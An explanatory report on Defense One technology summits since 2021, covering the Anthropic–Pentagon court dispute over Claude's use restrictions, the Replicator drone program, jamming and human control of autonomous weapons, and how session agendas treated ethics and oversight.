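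Defense One listed no speakers from Anthropic and devoted no session to the dispute. This is odd, because the terms on which companies supply frontier models were the biggest open question in that panel's subject. Nehmer's agency had even vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. Speakers may still have raised the dispute themselves.

In March, OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. In April, more than 580 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse classified military work, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. They argued that Google could not monitor its models on networks cut off from the internet, so "trust us" would be the only safeguard. By contrast, the Google employees who objected to Maven in 2018 knew what that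 project was for.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on almost every claim. Lin found that the government's entire justification was a four-page memo, and that its lawyers had backed away from the memo's main point, that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery. The company had no technical means of enforcing its restrictions and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism.

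The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation 2–1 on September 25 under a 2018 law that defines risk more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the opinion. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI "trapped in amber." Anthropic's good intentions made no difference under this law. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

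Katsas was right that a supplier can change its model with each new version, but this is equally true of OpenAI and Google. Anthropic differed from them because it had refused the Pentagon's terms. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the law targeted sabotage and deception, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

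On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request, because it had reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force, although Lin noted in an August order that the government was discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos.

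## What have speakers said about autonomous weapons and AI adoption since 2021?

Since 2021, officials at the summit have talked mostly about getting AI and drones to troops faster. Published accounts of their remarks contain little about testing and almost nothing about who would approve an attack. Yet in June 2026 the Pentagon's science chief said the "natural evolution" of the drones Ukrainians fly by hand was "AI-controlled or AI-enabled." "AI-controlled" could include the use that Anthropic had refused to allow.

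### Hicks on data, Ukraine and inflation

Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defense secretary, announced an AI and data program in her June 2021 interview. Within 90 days, teams would go to every combatant command (the headquarters that run US military operations) and "start to tie in their data," according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Budget Request Focused on Innovations for Warfighter, Hicks Says*. Technical experts would also look at how to bring AI to troops in the field. Gill (2021) reported in *DOD rolling out new AI and data accelerator initiative under JADC2 strategy* that the program was part of a plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services.

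Hicks was right to start with data, because AI can't use information in systems it can't access. The problem has lasted. On Defense One's 2026 agenda, the software company OpenText advertised its sponsored session by saying that every combatant command was still held back by "scattered, untagged, ungoverned" data. OpenText sells software to fix this, so it had a reason to make the problem sound universal.

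In June 2022, Hicks spoke mainly about arming Ukraine for the long term and about inflation, which she expected to delay some Pentagon programs. Defense One's *Ukraine Will Survive and the US is Preparing to Arm it* (2022) includes no remarks by her on AI or autonomy, and mentions drones only in a list of weapons that a Ukrainian minister had requested two weeks earlier. Hicks announced the Pentagon's best-known drone program in August 2023.

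The 2023 summit scheduled a session on rules for AI, titled "Managing the Monster." Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's policy office for emerging capabilities, and Charles Luftig, a deputy director of national intelligence, were to discuss "guardrails" and oversight, five months after the Pentagon had revised its directive on autonomous weapons. Other sessions were about building and using the technology. Maynard Holliday, the Pentagon's deputy chief technology officer, was to cover AI and swarming, and Lt. Gen. Alexus Grynkewich was to explain how US air forces in the Middle East were exploring autonomy. Kusti Salm of Estonia's defense ministry was to talk about joint weapons development in NATO. The 2023 and 2024 agendas list only the planned topics, not what the speakers said.

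### Replicator's target and result

Hicks announced the Replicator initiative in August 2023, mainly with China in mind. Its goal was to field thousands of "attritable" drones within two years. The Department of Defense (2024) used "attritable" for unmanned machines cheap enough that commanders can risk losing them.

Hicks called Replicator "a pathfinder," the word Robert Work had used for Maven, and said it would "speed the scaling of responsible autonomy." The second batch of purchases included software to make the other drones more autonomous and resilient, according to GovCIO's *Pentagon Ramps Up Tech Development for Replicator Program*. Another aim was to reduce the number of people needed to monitor the drones. Fielding thousands of drones with fewer people to watch them creates demand for software that does more by itself, though buying cheap drones does not give machines the decision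 to attack. Bajak (2023) saw the possibility of greater autonomy three months after the announcement, in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*.

Most of what is known about the result comes from people who worked on the effort. The Defense Innovation Unit told Congress in 2025 that it had made "enormous strides" toward fielding thousands of systems that summer. T.S. Allen, who directed the first phase until a few months before the deadline, said the goal was on track when he left. By then the team had delivered hundreds of drones to troops (Maher, 2025, *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*). That was well short of thousands, and none of these statements gives a final count. Harvard's Belfer Center repeated the unit's report that the effort was on track but questioned whether the Pentagon could sustain or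 repeat the process.

Allen said that an Army brigade commander whose unit had previously had no modern drones now counted Replicator's among its "most lethal assets." The brigade also gave the team a "laundry list" of things to fix. "We probably need to 10x what Replicator delivered," Allen said, according to MeriTalk.

Even ten times as many would be few by Ukrainian standards. The Defense Innovation Unit estimated that Ukraine made roughly two million drones in 2024, or about 5,500 a day. Ukraine therefore built about as many in a day as the Pentagon had hoped to field in two years. The comparison exaggerates the difference in military value, because many of the Ukrainian drones were small and simple, while Replicator also bought systems for use at sea. It is still a fair measure of how far the United States was from fighting with large numbers of drones.

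Replicator continued past its deadline. In December 2025 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, said it was "very much alive," Breaking Defense reported. The program had moved to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which was trying out drones in exercises and simulations. By March 2026 the group was responsible for larger one-way attack drones, while a separate effort called Drone Dominance handled small ones, according to a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing (2026). *Move Fast and Scale* (2026), a history of the program by Hicks and Sherman, a former speechwriter, presents it as a source of lessons for reform. Both have inside knowledge of the program, but they are assessing their own work.

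### The 2025 autonomy panel

The 2025 summit opened with a panel whose description covered the questions Replicator had left open. Defense One wrote that the rapid adoption of AI weapons raised "crucial questions about ethics, accountability, and control." The speakers were to discuss the risks of autonomous systems and how militaries could use them "responsibly and within the bounds of international law."

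No written account has turned up of what speakers said on the panel, in that afternoon's interview with Chris Brose of the weapons maker Anduril, or on the 2026 panel on edge AI. Defense One Radio (2025) released the Brose interview as a podcast, without a transcript. The podcast's description mentions faster innovation, purchasing bottlenecks and manufacturing, but not human control.

The choice of panelists shows which kinds of autonomy the organizer had in mind. One panelist, David Payne, ran Replicator 2, a follow-on program to protect bases from small drones. The case for automatic fire is strongest in defense, because a swarm may leave people only seconds to respond and the targets are machines. The rules are also loosest there, since the Pentagon's directive exempts some supervised base defenses from senior review. A mistake could still bring down a friendly or civilian aircraft.

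Dani Gibbons worked for Primordial Labs, whose software lets soldiers direct drones by speaking to them. Trey Treadwell was responsible for capabilities at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Brandon Tseng is president of Shield AI, which makes drones and the software that flies them. In Masters of Scale's *AI warfare and the race for a million-drone army*, Tseng said that using lethal force is "100% a human decision."

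In the same interview, Tseng said that Shield AI's tools let two engineers produce the software to fly a one-way attack drone in under two weeks. He said the same job would have taken 150 engineers 18 months four years earlier. By those figures, the labor has fallen from 2,700 engineer-months to about one. Tseng was selling the tools, and he did not say in the quoted passage how much of either figure was testing. If testing has not sped up as much as building, it will either become the main delay or be cut short.

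Tseng's rule also doesn't specify when the person decides. A person can decide by approving an attack on a particular truck or, in a looser sense, by launching a drone with orders to destroy any tank in a certain valley. Jamming is pushing militaries toward the second kind of decision.

### What jamming does to human control

An operator usually steers a small attack drone by radio while watching its video. A jammer drowns out those signals with noise on the same frequencies. Jamming works best near the target, because defenders keep their jammers there and the drone is often flying low, with hills or buildings between it and its operator. The link is therefore most likely to fail just before impact, when the operator most needs the video.

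Armies in Ukraine have found two main ways around radio jamming, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles. The simpler is a fiber-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone and carries the signals, which a jammer can't block. The cable keeps the operator in control to the end, but it limits the drone's range and can snag or break. The other is computer vision, where the operator picks out a vehicle while the link works and software on the drone steers toward it if the picture cuts out.

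With this kind of computer vision, a person still chooses the target but may be unable to stop the attack afterward. A drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour that loses its link 300 meters from the target flies on alone for about 11 seconds, and nobody can call it off if an ambulance pulls up beside the target in that time.

If jamming cuts the link before anyone has found a target, the drone can turn back, crash or look for a target itself. A drone that searches an area and attacks what it recognizes is an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition. People still control it, but only in advance, by choosing the area, the time limit and the kinds of objects it may attack, and by testing how reliably it recognizes them. The directive can allow this if commanders use enough judgment beforehand. It is harder to reconcile with the Pentagon's principle that people should be able to switch off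 a system that misbehaves. A timer or a geographic boundary can eventually stop the drone, but neither can respond to unexpected events.

In 2016, Roper warned about machines that act too fast for people to follow. A jammed drone can also leave people out of the decision, even when there is plenty of time to make it.

PubAffairs Bruxelles found that armies in Ukraine have so far used AI mainly to help people process data, identify targets and navigate. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said US forces must assume they will be "hunted by autonomous systems, jammed across the spectrum" (Harper, 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*).

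Edge AI, which runs on the drone or a nearby computer, can keep working when the connection fails. The 2026 summit had a panel on edge AI with Eric Davis of DARPA, Nina Khan of the Pentagon's operational energy office and two company executives. The panel's description covered hardware, maintenance, training and whether the systems would be "mission-ready," but not what a drone should be allowed to do once out of contact.

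### Robots in 2026

Joseph Jewell, the assistant defense secretary for science and technology, opened the 2026 summit by talking about Ukraine. He said expensive weapons would still matter but might work alongside "a hundred or a thousand drones controlled by AI," according to Defense One's *Shaped charges from coffee grounds?* (2026). He thought American industry could match Ukraine's scale with more sophisticated drones and said, "we need to do it."

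Jewell's phrase "AI-controlled or AI-enabled" covers very different levels of autonomy. An AI-enabled drone might only hold a steady course toward a target that a person has picked, whereas an AI-controlled one might pick the target itself. Large numbers of attacks favor AI control even without jamming, because an officer who spent ten seconds approving each of a thousand attacks would need almost three hours. The report of the speech includes nothing from Jewell about which decisions should stay with people.

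Rachel Riley, the chief of naval research, said a major challenge was to move from one person controlling one machine to one person controlling many, and that too many current attempts looked like "little kids playing soccer," according to Defense One's *Navy preps science-and-tech strategy built for speed and focus* (2026). Her office was funding research into how insects and birds swarm, in order to copy their coordination mathematically. Because no single bird directs a flock, the operator of a similar swarm would probably set goals for the group instead of steering each machine. The article does not quote Riley on whether the operator would also approve each attack.

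Jarred Conley, who leads maritime work at the Defense Innovation Unit, said commanders were increasingly willing to accept an "80% solution" and help improve it. He could point to an uncrewed boat that had just rescued two Army helicopter pilots, only four months after it first went into the water. Whether 80% is enough depends on what is missing. A boat with 80% of the desired range can still be useful, but a weapon that identifies targets correctly 80% of the time would get one in five wrong.

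Conley also supported a proposal in Congress for a combatant command for robots, more than three months before Hegseth announced one. Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will set up its own component of the new command.

### Luzeaux's lessons from Ukraine

Maj. Gen. Dominique Luzeaux, who works on NATO's digital transformation, thought the main lesson of Ukraine was coordination. "It's not just one drone making the difference," he said, according to Defense One's *NATO has 'changed a lot' in four years, transformation leader says* (2026). He wanted NATO to be able to combine systems from different countries, for example an American drone with a French sensor and a German command system. In Ukraine, reconnaissance drones find a target, attack drones hit it and other drones check the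 damage. Luzeaux said anything within five kilometers of the front was likely to be hit very soon. Forecast International's *D1 Tech Summit* (2026) says the danger now reaches 20 kilometers or more.

Luzeaux also said that Russia and Ukraine now counter each other's innovations in cycles of about six weeks. NATO was trying different defenses against drones every two or three months. This pace makes reliability hard to judge, because a test of target-recognition software may be out of date once the enemy changes its camouflage or the developers change the software. Frequent trials help only if testers also look for dangerous mistakes, and neither account of the talk includes anything about such checks.

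Later that day, in a sponsored session, Stephen Gordon of the software company Red Hat offered evidence that software mattered more than individual drones. He said Russian forces had advanced fastest where Ukrainian commanders were slow to adopt Delta, a system that puts all the army's battlefield data on one map. This is suggestive, but weaker commanders may have been slower to adopt Delta and worse at holding ground for other reasons. Commanders under the heaviest attack may also have had the least time to install it. Gordon also had a commercial reason to stress the role of software, because Red Hat sells it.

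### Baker on AI at a spy agency

Rear Adm. Michael Baker of the NGA was scheduled to discuss topics including "maintaining trust in data and algorithms," but the published accounts are mostly about AI adoption. In Defense One's *Want to join NGA?* (2026), Baker said that every new employee must show some ability with AI and that existing staff must take training. He uses an AI agent at work and hopes such tools will help him "predict and understand the future." He wants to innovate quickly while protecting security and avoiding "chaos."

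Baker described how the agency works in more detail in Dille's MeriTalk article. Computer vision first scans the images and helps analysts decide which ones to look at. The analysts then work out what the images mean, and their observations go back into the AI to improve it. Baker called this a "virtuous data cycle."

In this cycle, if the software passes over an important image and no analyst opens it, nobody corrects the mistake and the system doesn't learn from it. The agency could catch such errors by having analysts check a random sample of the rejected images. Neither article quotes Baker on whether it does this or how often its algorithms are wrong. According to Defense One, another NGA official had recently worried that employees would depend on AI so much that their skills would atrophy, which would make errors harder to spot.

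### How the session descriptions changed

None of the session descriptions in the 2026 program mentions ethics, accountability or international law, which the previous year's program had promised to discuss. The closest is Baker's "trust in data and algorithms," which is about whether the information is right. According to the description of Luzeaux's session, cheap drones and AI targeting were rewriting "the rules of engagement," but the only question it raised was what the West should learn for the next war. Risks named elsewhere in the program included disinformation and uncertain markets.

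| Year | What the program promised on limits and oversight |
|---|---|
| 2023 | A session on "guardrails" and public oversight of emerging technology |
| 2025 | A panel on the ethics, accountability and control of AI weapons, and on international law; a second panel on "secure, ethical deployment" |
| 2026 | Part of one interview, on trust in data and algorithms |

These descriptions show how Defense One chose to present the subject. The change doesn't show that speakers had become less concerned about ethics, because they can ignore an advertised topic or raise an unadvertised one. The 2026 program had no session devoted to the limits on AI weapons, in a year when the military was using AI to choose targets in Iran.

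On its main page for the 2026 summit, Defense One wrote that rivals of the United States were moving quickly, "often without ethical or policy constraints," and that America had to turn its technology into "sustained operational dominance."
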